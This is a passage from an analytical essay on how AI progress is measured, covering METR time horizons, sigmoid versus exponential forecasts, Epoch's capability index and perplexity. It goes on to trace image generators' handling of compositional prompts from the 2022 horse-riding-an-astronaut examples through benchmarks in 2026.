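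- At 95% success, p/(1 − p) is 19, whose logarithm is 2.94. Dividing by 0.53 gives 5.6, which means that the tasks must be about 260 times shorter than 870 minutes. The implied 95% horizon is about 3 minutes.

The same steps give a 99% horizon of about nine seconds. These figures assume that shortening a task raises the odds of success at the same rate at every length. But a model might fail some very short tasks for reasons unrelated to length, or because the task is faulty. METR gives this possibility as one reason for not publishing a 99% horizon. Measuring one would also require many more tasks, including very short ones, which are hard to design and time.

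The extrapolation is also very sensitive to the 50% and 80% horizons it starts from. For Claude Mythos Preview, these are roughly 16 and 4 hours, which give a β of 1 and a 95% horizon of about 50 minutes, some fifteen times that of Opus 4.6. Both inputs are rounded, and the 16-hour figure is at the limit of what METR's tasks can measure, so the gap may reflect errors in the estimates more than a real difference between the models.

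Marcus's main complaint in *Misplaced panic over AI progress* (May 2026) is the low success threshold. He wrote that the trouble with generative AI has always been reliability, which a graph of 50% success does not address "at all". The arithmetic supports him on the level models have reached but not on the trend, because METR finds very similar growth at 50% and 80% success and expects the same at higher success rates, though it has not measured them.

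A model with a 50% success rate may succeed consistently on some tasks and fail consistently on others. METR looked at tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, a range that includes GPT-5's horizon of a little over two hours. GPT-5 succeeded every time on about a third of them, failed every time on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. A model can therefore have a long horizon and still always fail at a certain kind of task.

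### How firm the numbers are

To locate a model's 50% point, METR needs some tasks that the model usually fails, and by spring 2026 it was running short of them. The confidence interval for Opus 4.6 spanned 5 to 66 hours, and Lee quotes METR's David Rein as saying, "When we say the measurement is extremely noisy, we really mean it." In March, METR (2026) corrected a statistical mistake, which lowered recent models' 50% horizons by up to 20% and reduced the figure for Opus 4.6 from 14.5 hours to 12. In May, it added a notice that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable. METR had timed people on only five of its 31 tasks of eight hours or more and had estimated the times for the rest.

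The speed of the trend depends partly on which tasks METR includes. In January 2026 it enlarged its collection from 170 tasks to 228, and the doubling time for models since 2023 fell from 165 days to 131. The estimated time horizon for one version of GPT-4 fell by 57%, while GPT-5's rose by 55%. METR thinks the new tasks probably have a slightly different spread of difficulty.

Errors in the human times affect the trend much less than they affect the horizons themselves. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, a reanalysis from November 2026, ErnestScribbler (2026) carried the uncertainty about those times through the whole calculation and found that the doubling time never changed by as much as 10%. Taking account of people's failed attempts raised the horizons by 28 to 47%, and a systematic error as large as the usual difference between testers would raise or lower them by a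 factor of 2.3. The doubling time is more stable because an error that doubles every human time also doubles every horizon, which leaves the slope of the line unchanged. The slope would change if METR's testers on harder tasks were better programmers than those on easy ones, but ErnestScribbler did not have the data to check that.

The human baseline can matter far more if the time horizon is defined differently. *Claude now has a horizon of 444 billion minutes(!)* defines it as the task length at which a model and METR's testers do equally well. It takes the number in its title, about 845,000 years, as a sign that Claude had roughly caught up with those testers, who had no strong incentive to succeed. If better motivated people did about twice as well on the longest tasks, the horizon for Claude Opus 4.5 would be 35.9 minutes.

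Other critics question whether the tasks resemble real work. In *Against the METR graph*, Witkin points out that the tasks involve no other people, few limits on resources and few mistakes with serious consequences. He also objects that METR recruited a small, biased sample of testers from its own contacts. METR concedes much of the criticism about realism. Its own studies found that AI agents did worse on messier tasks, and much worse when METR judged the whole result instead of scoring it automatically.

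Naam compared the graph with data from inside AI companies. At Google, models succeeded 80% of the time on real tasks of around nine minutes. At OpenAI the figure was 16 minutes, after he adjusted for vague or impossible requests. METR-style estimates for current models were 41 times as long as Google's figure and 33 times as long as OpenAI's. Some of the gap comes from how people time the tasks, because experts in a field may work up to ten times as fast as METR's testers, which makes the same job count as shorter. Naam also found that OpenAI's 80% figure grew much more slowly between June and October 2026 than an extension of METR's trend predicts. This is a more serious problem for forecasts of real work than the gap itself, because a constant gap would be consistent with exponential growth.

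In November 2026, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) presented METR's new results on tasks that were much longer and more open-ended than those in its earlier tests. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), some abilities were still growing exponentially, but models were weaker at tasks that require judgment. When METR asked models to design new tests of AI systems, its staff found none of the tests useful. It is not surprising that growth is fastest in areas such as coding and mathematics, where a computer can check the answers and companies can therefore train models by trial and error.

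### The sigmoid dispute

No exponential growth lasts forever. Many processes, such as the spread of an epidemic, follow a sigmoid, an S-shaped curve that looks exponential at first, climbs fastest at a turning point halfway to its ceiling, and then levels off. When METR fitted a sigmoid to its time horizons, the turning point was far in the future. METR calls the sigmoid a poor fit because it has seen no sign of a slowdown. It explains that when the data cover only the left side of the S, small differences in the data produce very different ceilings.

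In *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?*, Ge, Bastani and Bastani (2026) fitted their own sigmoid to METR's horizons for 15 leading models up to November 2025. The curve's turning point was June 6, 2025, so by this fit the slowdown had already begun. Its mean squared error was 27, compared with 340 for METR's exponential. With horizons measured in minutes, these figures correspond to typical errors of about 5 and 18 minutes.

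The comparison between the sigmoid and the exponential is less one-sided than it looks, as Ge and colleagues acknowledge. Their sigmoid has three adjustable parameters, one more than the exponential. They also fitted their curve by minimizing errors in minutes, while METR minimizes errors in the logarithm of the time horizon. Early models had horizons of a few seconds, so even a tenfold error on one of them adds almost nothing in minutes, and the last few models largely determine the fit. On a logarithmic scale, a twofold error counts the same for every model.

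To explain why growth would slow, Ge and colleagues also modeled ability as the product of two technologies, the basic language model and the later training in reasoning. They assumed that each follows its own sigmoid, so when one levels off, the other can keep the total rising. They proved that a product of several such curves with evenly spaced turning points grows roughly exponentially until the last turning point, then flattens. In their fit, basic models reached their turning point in November 2024, and reasoning was projected to reach its own in June 2026. After that, only a new breakthrough could sustain exponential growth. They called continued growth plausible, but wanted to show how fragile the forecasts were.

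Scott Alexander's Astral Codex Ten post *The Sigmoids Won't Save You* ranked the paper first in a list of premature sigmoid forecasts, ahead of official forecasts that solar power would stop growing and that falling birth rates would level off, both of which had been wrong year after year. The next model released after the analysis performed far above the paper's curve.

METR's figures show how far the sigmoid forecast fell short. A sigmoid is halfway to its ceiling at its turning point. Leading models had time horizons of around 100 minutes near that point, so this curve levels off at roughly 200 minutes. METR had already estimated 289 minutes for Claude Opus 4.5, although the interval began at 110, and it then estimated 12 hours for Opus 4.6. METR's newer tasks had raised the estimate for GPT-5 by 55%, but raising the ceiling by the same proportion brings it to only a little over five hours,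 less than half the Opus 4.6 estimate. That estimate also surprised people who expected growth to continue. *i underestimated ai capabilities again* reports a median guess, made in early 2026, of 24 hours by the end of the year, and Opus 4.6 reached half of that within weeks.

The overshoot is evidence against a ceiling near 200 minutes. It is weaker evidence against the two-part theory, whose forecast stays close to METR's until July 2026. By then, METR's original tasks had stopped giving reliable results, so they can't show whether reasoning reached its turning point on schedule.

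For anyone without a detailed theory, Alexander suggests Lindy's Law, a rule of thumb that a process will probably last about as long again as it already has. If the trend began in 2019, it has run for seven years, and under this rule the chance that it survives another t years is 7/(7 + t), which is 78% for two years and 50% for seven. The rule is a reasonable default for someone who knows nothing else, but forecasters do know some things, such as how fast companies are building data centers. Alexander agrees that a good model of such causes is better than the rule.

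### Two scales for the same models

The research group Epoch AI summarizes progress in another way. Its Epoch Capabilities Index, or ECI, combines the results of many benchmarks into one number per model, using this formula:

score = σ(α(C − D))

C is the model's capability, D is the benchmark's difficulty, and α is how sharply the benchmark separates weaker models from stronger ones. On a benchmark with an α of 1, a model that scores 88% is 2 units above the benchmark's difficulty, because σ(2) is 0.88. A model that scores 27% is 1 unit below it, because σ(−1) is 0.27, so the two models are 3 units apart. A model at 50% would score 23 percentage points higher than the weaker model but be only 1 unit above it. Most models have been tested on only some of the benchmarks, so Epoch looks for the values of C, D and α that best reproduce all the scores it has, then rescales the result.

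METR's formula has the same form, with log h in place of C and log t in place of D. METR estimates ability as log h, which has risen along a fairly straight line, much as the ECI has. The curve becomes exponential when METR converts log h back into hours.

Naam cites a rule of thumb that five ECI points correspond to one doubling of the 80% time horizon. A series of models that gained ten points a year would form a straight line on Epoch's graph, while its time horizon would quadruple every year. Jaeho Lee's *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* gives GPT-6 Astra an ECI of 166 and OpenAI's earlier GPT-5.6 Sol an ECI of 162. That lead looks like about 2.5% on the index, but the rule of thumb converts it to a time horizon 74% longer, so the same two models can be used to show either steady or explosive progress.

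### Why neither scale measures capability itself

Measuring how fast something grows requires an interval scale, on which each unit represents the same amount. Celsius is an interval scale because the step from 10 to 20 degrees is as large as the step from 20 to 30. Saying that something doubles also requires a true zero, which Celsius lacks, so 20 degrees is not twice as hot as 10.

Hours of human work have equal units and a true zero, so it is meaningful to say that time horizons have grown exponentially, and this was true up to the limit of METR's original tasks. The claim is harder to support when people replace "hours" with "capability". METR gave Claude Opus 4.5 a horizon of 320 minutes in January 2026, and its successor reached about 720 a few weeks later. If capability were proportional to hours, that one update would have added more capability than all the progress from the first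 computers to Opus 4.5. Hardly anyone believes this, so the relationship between capability and hours must be less direct, and it cannot be determined from the data.

Much of the exponential may come from measuring difficulty by how long people take. Harder problems usually take people disproportionately longer. Suppose each equal step up in difficulty doubles the time a person needs. A model that climbs one step every few months then has a horizon that doubles every few months, although it is improving at a constant pace. Marcus and Ernest Davis criticized the use of human time as a measure of difficulty when METR's graph first became popular. In *The latest AI scaling graph* (2025), they praised the care that had gone into the tasks but called the graph's premise flawed.

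There is also direct evidence that multiplying human time by the same factor does not always add the same amount of difficulty for AI systems. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) reanalyzed data from 228 tasks and 26 systems without assuming that difficulty for AI rises linearly with the logarithm of human time. Difficulty hardly rose between 2 and 30 minutes of human time. Going from a horizon of 3 minutes to one of 30 was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold gains. Leading models' horizons rose through much of this easier range between 2023, when GPT-4 reached about 4 minutes, and December 2024, when OpenAI's o1 reached about 40. Some of the apparent acceleration in 2024 may therefore come from how little difficulty rose across these tasks.

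The ECI has a similar weakness. Its units are equal only because Epoch assumes that every benchmark follows the same logistic curve, apart from shifting and stretching. Other S-shaped curves could fit the scores about as well and would space the models differently. Even a perfect scale of success on benchmark questions would not measure general ability, just as someone who gets six answers right on a math test is not 50% better at math than someone who gets four.

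In November 2026 METR reported that, since October 2025, Anthropic's models had improved 1.9 times as fast as before on Anthropic's own version of the ECI. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* described this as roughly two years of progress in one. The real acceleration was smaller if a point near the top of that index represents less capability than a point lower down, and larger if it represents more.

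Defenders of these measures can answer that physicists once faced the same problem. Early thermometers with different liquids disagreed about the spacing of degrees, and physicists got a sound scale only after they had a better theory of heat. A theory of intelligence may one day provide such a scale for AI. Until then, the ranking of models is much more reliable than the distances between them. A trend in hours can also give good forecasts of hours without measuring anything deeper, which is useful to a company that pays people by the hour. Of the two claims in Premise 1, the claim that task lengths grew exponentially for several years is well supported for software tasks that a program can score, but the claim that intelligence grew exponentially does not yet refer to a defined quantity.

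### Perplexity as a yardstick

On November 30, 2026, OpenAI's Sam Altman and Greg Brockman proposed that AI companies agree on limits to how far their systems may exceed human ability. Such limits require a common measure, and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, suggested perplexity, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (2026).

Perplexity measures how well a model predicts text. At each point, the model assigns a probability to every possible next fragment. Perplexity is 1 divided by the geometric mean of the probabilities it assigned to the fragments that came next, so a perfect predictor would have a perplexity of 1. If a model assigned those fragments probabilities of 1/2 and 1/8, the geometric mean would be 1/4 and the perplexity would be 4. This is the same average uncertainty as choosing among four equally likely options.

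Anyone with suitable text can calculate perplexity without timing people or scoring tasks, and it doesn't run out of hard questions as METR's tasks did. But its units are equal only as a measure of prediction, and nobody knows how much more capable a model is when its perplexity falls from 4 to 3.

Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, published his company's figures on this measure four days later in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026) and offered to work with OpenAI on it. He also objected that perplexity misses much of what makes models capable and is easy to game, and that a limit on it would push companies toward more reinforcement learning, in which a model tries tasks and training strengthens whatever succeeded. Such training can make a model better at completing tasks without making it any better at predicting ordinary text.

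Kaplan's post also weakens the case for using computing power as a stand-in for capability. He wrote that better algorithms had contributed most of the recent growth. He also wrote that most of the Claude models of 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, took fewer than 10^26 operations to train, and that outside estimates had usually been too high.

### Compositional ability in these measures

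None of these measures isolates the ability that Marcus says has not improved. A programmer who fixes a fault in a large system has to track which parts affect which others, so METR's tasks require some compositional and relational reasoning. They also require much else, including knowledge of programming languages, which models have in abundance. METR does not hold the parts fixed while varying their combinations, as Hupkes and colleagues do in their systematicity test, so a longer horizon could come from better recombination, more knowledge, or fewer errors at each step of a long task.

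Many tests of binding would also barely affect a model's result on METR's scale. A person needs only a second or two to see whether a red cube is on a blue one, so a model that always got this wrong would fail only tasks at the short end of the scale.

The ECI averages over many benchmarks, so it can hide even broad differences between abilities. GPT-6 Astra had the highest ECI when Lee compared the leading models, and a record 170 on an index of mathematics alone, but Claude Fable 5.1 scored higher in software, by 167 to 164. We can therefore learn very little from the ECI about anything as specific as binding. A high ECI also does not guarantee good everyday work. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) tested six models on tasks from Epoch's own work, and none met the standard that Epoch expects of its employees, not even the two with the highest ECI.

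Suppose that one fragment in a thousand depends on who did what to whom, and that a model gives the right fragment a probability of one half in those cases, as if guessing between two people. If it learns to predict the right fragment with certainty in every such case, and nothing else changes, its perplexity falls by a factor of 2^(1/1000), or about 0.07%. A model could therefore go from guessing to perfect binding with almost no change in perplexity, or greatly improve its perplexity while still guessing in these cases.

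## Image generators and prompts that combine objects

Image generators made premise 3 famous, and they are a good way to test it. A generator has to put every object and property in the right place, and anyone can look at the picture and see whether it did. Researchers and bloggers have kept using the same kinds of prompt since 2022, which lets readers compare generators over more than four years.

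### The horse and the astronaut

OpenAI introduced DALL-E 2 in April 2022. Marcus and Davis (2022), in *A very preliminary analysis of DALL-E 2*, found the system's images extremely impressive but noticed a recurring mistake, a failure of binding. When a caption gave a feature to one object, the feature usually appeared somewhere in the picture, but not always on that object.

DALL-E 2's best-known picture was of an astronaut riding a horse, and in May Google's Imagen drew the same scene at least as well. But all four Imagen pictures that Marcus examined for a horse riding an astronaut were wrong. Other researchers suggested fairly harmless explanations. The training set might have been unsuitable or poorly captioned, or Imagen might have had enough common sense to reject the idea. Then Behnam Neyshabur, a Google scientist, reworded the prompt and got a picture of a horse riding an astronaut.

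Marcus reasoned that since Imagen could draw the scene, the problem had to be in linking the sentence to the picture. He concluded that Imagen did not understand the phrase "a horse riding an astronaut", and that its success with the astronaut on the horse therefore probably came from something more like matching keywords than working out the meaning from the phrase's parts and grammar.

The first conclusion is premature, because a generator may in effect weigh how well a picture fits the prompt against how common such pictures are. It could then produce a familiar scene when a short prompt asks for a rare one, but produce the rare scene when the prompt is more explicit. Such a generator would be sensitive to who rides whom, but not sensitive enough, and its successors would probably improve gradually. Marcus thought the problem required a system that derives the meaning of a whole from its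 parts and their grammar, and that nobody yet knew how to build one.

He also admitted that he was doing "science from the tea leaves", because Google had not let him try Imagen. But he pointed to a second kind of failure. When a laboratory at Berkeley requested a red cone on a gray cube on a blue cylinder, with a green cube nearby, Imagen left out the gray cube and put the red cone on a blue cube.

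### The first counts

*Testing Relational Understanding in Text-Guided Image Generation* (Conwell and Ullman, 2022) tested DALL-E 2 on 15 basic relations. Eight were physical, such as "in", "on" and "under", and seven involved an agent, such as "pushing" and "helping". For each relation, Conwell and Ullman picked random pairs from a list of twelve things, including a box, a teacup, a robot and an iguana, with a few restrictions to keep the sentences sensible. This gave 75 prompts, such as "a teacup under a cylinder". They took the first 18 images that DALL-E 2 produced for each prompt and showed them in a grid to some of their 169 participants, who were asked to select every image that matched.

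On average, participants accepted 22% of the images, with 28% accepted for relations with an agent and 17% for physical ones. "Touching" had the highest rate, at 42%, but the rate varied widely depending on what was pictured. Participants accepted 87% of the images of a child touching a bowl and 11% of those of a monkey touching an iguana. DALL-E 2 also easily drew a spoon in a cup but not a cup on a spoon. Conwell and Ullman concluded that its successes probably came from the many pictures of spoons in cups in its training data. A system that understood "in" and "on" should be able to apply them to any two suitable objects.

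Because the objects were chosen at random, this experiment is much better evidence than the horse and astronaut example, which Marcus chose because the scene was so odd. However, the experiment had no human-drawn pictures for comparison, so the highest score one could reasonably expect is unknown. Conwell and Ullman also suspected that participants had judged the vaguer relations generously, since a picture of one robot touching another can pass for one robot helping another.

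They pointed to the system's design as a possible cause. DALL-E 2 starts from random noise and removes it step by step to produce a picture. A second network, CLIP, scores how well a picture matches a text, and this score steers the process toward the prompt. CLIP receives word order only as a signal of each word's position, which later processing could easily obscure. CLIP still captured some information about relations, as its scores correlated moderately (0.39) with the participants' judgments.

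Leivada, Murphy and Marcus (2022) tested DALL-E 2 on eight grammatical constructions in August and October that year, using the first set of pictures for each prompt without selecting among them. Prompts for a dog chasing a man and a man chasing a dog produced pictures that nobody could reliably tell apart. When the prompt described a man drinking water and a woman drinking orange juice, everyone in the pictures had orange juice. A prompt for a woman without a handbag produced pictures that included one. By the age of three, English-speaking children use word order to work out who does what.

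### The bet between Alexander and Vitor

Scott Alexander thought that a slightly better language model would solve most of these problems within months. One of his readers, Vitor, called this naive and wrote that solving them would take something close to full human intelligence. In June 2022 they bet $100 on five prompts, which Astral Codex Ten's *Now I Really Won That AI Bet* lists:

- a woman in a library with a raven on her shoulder and a key in the raven's mouth, in stained glass
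- a man in a factory looking at a cat in a top hat, in oils
- a child crossing a desert on a llama that has a bell on its tail, as digital art
- an astronaut in space holding a fox that wears lipstick, as a 3D render
- a farmer in a cathedral holding a red basketball, in pixel art

Most of the prompts pair an item with an unlikely owner. A generator that relies only on which things usually go together will put the hat on the man and the lipstick on the astronaut. The lipstick error did occur in 2022.

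On June 1, 2025, Alexander would choose the best generator then available and make ten images for each prompt. He would win if at least three of the five prompts had at least one image that was right in every detail. Robots could stand in for people, because some generators of the time refused to draw humans. If the two men disagreed, the writer Gwern would decide.

Alexander claimed victory after three months, based on pictures from Imagen. His readers objected, and Edwin Chen, who ran the data-labeling company Surge, had his staff judge the pictures. They accepted only the picture of the cat. The llama had no clear bell on its tail, and the basketball was more orange than red. Alexander withdrew the claim and waited. The table shows the scores over the three years.

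| Date | Generator | Prompts right | Judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| June 2022 | Best then available | 0 of 5 | Alexander |
| September 2022 | Imagen | 1 of 5 (cat) | Surge |
| January 2024 | DALL-E 3 | 2 of 5 (cat, farmer) | Surge |
| December 2024 | Imagen 3 | 3 of 5 (cat, farmer, llama) | Alexander |
| June 2025 | GPT-4o | 5 of 5 | Gwern |

The terms required much less than reliable performance. A generator that gets a prompt right only 7% of the time has about an even chance of at least one success in ten tries, because the chance of failing all ten is 0.93^10, or about 0.48. The scores up to 2024 are therefore compatible with a generator that mostly failed and sometimes got lucky, which is how Alexander came to see them.

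The last result is stronger because, according to Alexander, GPT-4o produced all the winning pictures on the first try. If its average success rate on these prompts had been 55% or lower, its chance of getting all five right would have been at most about 5%.

Alexander then tried a harder prompt, which asked for a fox wearing lipstick, holding a red basketball under its arm and reading a newspaper with a given headline, while a raven on its shoulder held a key in its mouth. GPT-4o could not get this quite right. He compared the failure to that of a person who hears a long description once and tries to draw it from memory. If so, the failure would reflect a limit on how many things a system can handle at once, like the limit Halford and colleagues measured in people. Alexander conceded that the comparison is imperfect, because the generator has access to the prompt the whole time. He expected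 the problem to end once generators could draw one part of a picture, check the prompt and then draw the next.

### New prompts in June and July 2025

The same month, Marcus tried Google's newest generator, Imagen 4, in *Image generation*. It was far better than the original in some respects, especially at putting text into pictures, but it still failed all four times to put a horse on an astronaut and got the colored blocks wrong. When he asked for a woman writing with her left hand and wearing a watch on her right showing 3:20, Imagen 4 put the watch on the wrong hand and gave the wrong time.

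OpenAI's o3 did better on some of Marcus's old examples but failed with the watch. He then asked for a tree on top of a monkey, using new words in case OpenAI had trained its models on his famous example. ChatGPT drew a tree growing out of the monkey, acknowledged the mistake and made it again. Three years after the first horse prompt, the leading companies' systems still failed on requests of a few words. Results differed between companies, so a failure by Imagen 4 did not prove that the whole field had made no progress.

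In his reply to Alexander's victory post, Marcus asked GPT-4o to draw five characters in a row on a stage: a person with one arm, a dog with five legs, a bear with three heads, a child holding a donkey, and a doctor carrying a bicycle with no wheels. All four of its attempts failed. In the first picture, he listed a second arm, a missing head and a wheel on the bicycle as errors, but mentioned none in the order of the characters or in who was carrying what.

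Marcus also reported that GPT-4o succeeded on a new prompt, similar to those in the bet, for a scientist in a nightclub holding a blue frisbee with a red basketball on top. GPT-4o could evidently handle more than the five published prompts, but a handful of examples can't show how well it generalizes.

### Davis's reruns

Ernest Davis, a computer scientist at New York University and Marcus's frequent coauthor, had long favored examples with unusual body parts. In *Don't Ride This Bike!*, Marcus and Davis (2024), both sharp critics of image generators, recalled that by October 2022 DALL-E 2 was confusing relations and properties less often than in the spring, but could still almost never follow instructions about the parts of an object.

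Davis (2024), in *Rerunning experiments on text to image generation with unusual object/body part specifications*, reused his earlier prompts with ChatGPT-4o, giving it three tries at each and explaining what was wrong after each failure. When asked for a rabbit with four ears, ChatGPT-4o drew a rabbit with two and described it as having four. After the third try, 11 of the 17 prompts still had no correct picture.

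In July 2025, Davis (2025) reran all 17 prompts and published the results under the same title. ChatGPT-4o now failed on only four of those 11, and also on one new prompt. It drew the rabbit with four ears on the first attempt, and it drew a violin without a bridge, as instructed. Davis judged the system "very substantially improved", and even its incorrect images were mostly closer to correct than before.

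His notes on the four remaining failures show what had become difficult:

- An airplane was to have an eagle's wings in place of its own, but kept both kinds.
- A bicycle without wheels lost them after a correction, but its chain was wrong.
- A bicycle with orange pedals showed only one of the two.
- A coffee cup with many holes still held coffee.

Only the airplane picture clearly fails to combine the requested parts. The other three pictures show mistakes about how bicycles and cups work, which the prompts did not mention. The new prompt, for a bicycle with both pedals visible, led to a similar mistake, as the first picture had pedals that nobody could have turned. Knowing how things work matters for general intelligence, but it is a different ability from combining the parts that a sentence names.

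The comparison is limited because Davis was the only judge, he used only 17 prompts, and a system that gets two corrections has an easier task than one that must succeed on the first try. But he used the same prompts and procedure both times, and he had no stake in finding an improvement. His list of experiments, *Reports on Informal Experiments*, included no later rerun as of late May 2026.

### Reversed and combined relations

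In *Evaluating Compositional Scene Understanding in Multimodal Generative Models*, Fu, Lee and colleagues (2025) repeated the Conwell and Ullman experiment with DALL-E 3. They had to alter 25 of the 75 prompts because OpenAI's rules blocked scenes of hitting and kicking. For every relation tested in both studies, people accepted more of the images than in the original study. Average agreement for "in", "on" and "near" rose from below 40% to above 80%.

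For one relation between two objects, this experiment contradicts Marcus's early 2024 verdict, which he based partly on the same generator. But the prompts had been public since August 2022, and Fu and colleagues then ran two new, harder tests.

For the first test, Fu and colleagues reversed 30 of the prompts, so that a tiger chasing a rabbit became a rabbit chasing a tiger. Agreement fell significantly. It dropped sharply for "on", "in" and "chasing" but hardly changed for "near" and "touching", as expected, since those relations mean the same in both directions. They attributed the drop to the rarity of such scenes in training data. To check this, they used a language model to measure how probable each sentence was. Less probable sentences had worse pictures, but the correlation was only 0.09, so either rarity explains little of the difference or the probability of a sentence is a poor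 guide to how often such scenes appear in pictures.

The second test had 60 prompts, each with three things and two relations, such as a spoon tied to a box that is near a cylinder. Agreement was fairly low for most combinations, though a few did well. So DALL-E 3 had improved greatly on single relations but was still not reliable at combining them.

In the same study, Fu and colleagues also tested five models that interpret pictures, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The models had to identify the relation shared by a set of example images and decide whether a new image showed it too. All five did worse than people, and they did no better than chance on problems with more than five objects. The test did not directly measure how many objects an image generator can draw.

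### Scenes with many elements

*Easier Painting than Thinking* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2025) introduced T2I-CoReBench, a benchmark with much more crowded scenes. A prompt may name about 25 objects, give one subject about 20 attributes, or set up about 15 relations among no more than ten objects. Each prompt has a checklist of yes-or-no questions, such as whether the object in the center is green. Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash answers the questions from the picture, and the score is the percentage of elements that are right.

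By early 2026 Li and colleagues had tested 38 generators. The table shows some of the results.

| Generator | Objects (about 25) | Attributes (about 20) | Relations (about 15) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large | 57.5 | 60.0 | 32.9 |
| Seedream 3.0 | 79.9 | 78.0 | 63.7 |
| Seedream 4.5 | 92.0 | 87.1 | 77.7 |
| GPT-Image | 84.1 | 75.9 | 72.7 |
| GPT-Image-1.5 | 87.0 | 83.4 | 76.9 |
| Nano Banana | 85.7 | 77.9 | 72.6 |
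| Nano Banana Pro | 91.9 | 85.5 | 83.4 |

GPT-Image, the generator that won Alexander's bet as part of GPT-4o, got about four relations in 15 wrong on these prompts. Google's Nano Banana Pro got two or three of 15 wrong, so even the best generator would rarely draw a whole scene without a mistake. The number of elements can't be the only thing that makes a prompt hard, since the prompts about relations have the fewest elements and the lowest scores.

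Between the two releases in the table, scores on relations rose by about 14 points for Seedream, 4 for GPT-Image and 11 for Nano Banana. The medium-sized Stable Diffusion fell from 35.4 to 33.1 between versions 3 and 3.5. The other three models' gains are what one would expect if generators have gradually become more sensitive to sentence structure. They are harder to explain if generators just match keywords until someone invents a different kind of system.

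Li and colleagues wrote the prompts with the help of models that included Claude Sonnet 4, which came out in May 2025. Stable Diffusion 3.5 came out in 2024 and GPT-Image in March 2025, so neither could have trained on the finished benchmark. The score for relations rose from 32.9 with Stable Diffusion 3.5 to 72.7 with GPT-Image. If the scoring is sound, this gain refutes the strong form of premise 3 for images.

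Automatic scoring is a weakness of this research. *SANEval* (Pramanik, Nielsen and colleagues, 2026) tested six generators, including GPT-Image and Nano Banana, with a method that first locates the objects in a picture and then checks their positions, number and attributes. The generators scored between 0.34 and 0.46 out of 1 on simple prompts about position, and between 0.15 and 0.26 on prompts written by people. These scores are low, but their correlation with four people's ratings of 500 of the pictures was only 0.22. Scores from two older benchmarks had correlations of about zero with the human ratings.

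One of the two was GenEval, on which the best generators' scores have risen from 0.61 in 2023 to about 0.90. Neither that rise nor the low SANEval scores are strong evidence on their own. The checklists have firmer support, because Li and colleagues found that Gemini's answers agreed well with human judgment. The improvement since 2022 also appears in experiments with human judges.

### Whether larger generators can close the gap

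*Right Looks, Wrong Reasons*, a March 2026 survey by Vatsa and colleagues, gives three reasons why scaling will not be enough. Training captions almost never mention what is absent from a picture, so generators do not learn negation. The attention mechanism, which determines how much each word affects each part of the picture, uses continuous values, so it is unsuited to yes-or-no logic. The usual quality measures give higher scores to pictures that look plausible than to pictures that meet every condition. The survey also finds that generators that can handle negation, counting or spatial relations separately fail badly when a prompt combines them.

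The T2I-CoReBench results are evidence against the first reason, at least as an absolute barrier. About a fifth of the 25 objects in a typical prompt are forbidden, meaning they must not appear in the image. Nano Banana Pro made mistakes on about 8% of all the objects. Even if every mistake had been drawing a forbidden object, it would still have left out about three in five of the forbidden objects. DALL-E 2 had earlier drawn the handbag that Leivada and colleagues wanted left out.

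The claim about scaling is harder to test because companies change many things at once and rarely publish how large their generators are. Some improvement has come from sources other than size. *Scaling Properties of Text Conditioning in Visual Generation* (2026) describes a change in how a prompt guides the open generator Qwen-Image. In a matched comparison, the change raised its score for relations on T2I-CoReBench from 80.0 to 87.7. Adjusting how text reaches an existing generator is a much smaller step than the fundamental advances in representation and reasoning that Vatsa and colleagues consider necessary, although they could argue that the gain supports them because it required a change in method.

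### Generators in 2026

In April 2026 a user of ChatGPT Images 2.0 requested a horse riding an astronaut who was riding a pelican on a bicycle. Willison (2026), a programmer who has long tested models by asking for pelicans on bicycles, posted the result. All four were in the right order, though the astronaut had oddly flexible toes. The generator also added a police car and an unrequested road sign that read "WHY ARE YOU LIKE THIS".

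The picture includes the reversal that Imagen failed to draw in 2022, within a chain of three relations. Someone chose to share this one picture, so it does not give a success rate, and by 2026 horses on astronauts were a well-known internet joke. Still, it is a clear example of a generator correctly drawing a scene unlike what photographs usually show.

By then Marcus had moved on to bicycles, and in *ChatGPT's “powerful new image engine”* he found several mistakes in a labeled diagram, though it was better than the ones he had shown before. One label called the large gear at the back a rear brake. He then requested a tall tandem with a rack and panniers, and the image showed the gear-changing mechanism inside the back wheel. He took the errors to mean that the generator doesn't know what the parts are for. He added that the average person could not have drawn the tandem either. That makes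 it a harder standard than the horse and the astronaut, where a child can tell whether the horse is on top.

A much larger test, *GenOlympiad* (Hu, Bell and Zheng, 2026), followed in October with 801 prompts that are especially hard for image generators. One prompt is for a compass whose needle points at the setting sun, and another is for 23 dice that add up to 131. A picture passes only if it meets every hard requirement. Nano Banana Pro had the best score of any image generator, 23.9 out of 100, and OpenAI's GPT-Image-2.5 scored 14.9.

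These scores are low partly by design. Hu and colleagues tested their tasks on five generators and kept those they did badly on, so the scores are weak evidence of how generators handle ordinary prompts. Comparisons between generators outside those five avoid this bias. Of these, GPT-Image-1 (the generator from the bet) scored 5.2 and GPT-Image-2.5 scored 14.9, while Nano Banana scored 5.5 and Nano Banana Pro scored 23.9. A second run of GPT-Image-2.5 gave 14.2, so chance does not explain gaps of this size. The gains were uneven. From GPT-Image-1 to GPT-Image-2.5, the spatial reasoning score rose from 1.3 to 18.4, but the world knowledge score rose only from 3.9 to 6.8.

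GPT-Image-2.5 more than doubled its score, to 33.0, when the language model GPT-5.6 Sol rewrote the prompts first. On prompts that require a calculation, such as the dice prompt, its score rose from 6.5 to 55.8. Evidently it could draw many of these scenes once another model had worked out what should be in them, much as Imagen could draw its horse once Neyshabur had found the right words. On spatial reasoning, however, rewriting the prompts lowered the score from 18.4 to 12.5. GPT-6 Astra, a language model that wrote computer code to draw each picture, scored highest at 40.5, though its pictures were less attractive. Progress here looks smaller if only the image generator is counted rather than the whole system.

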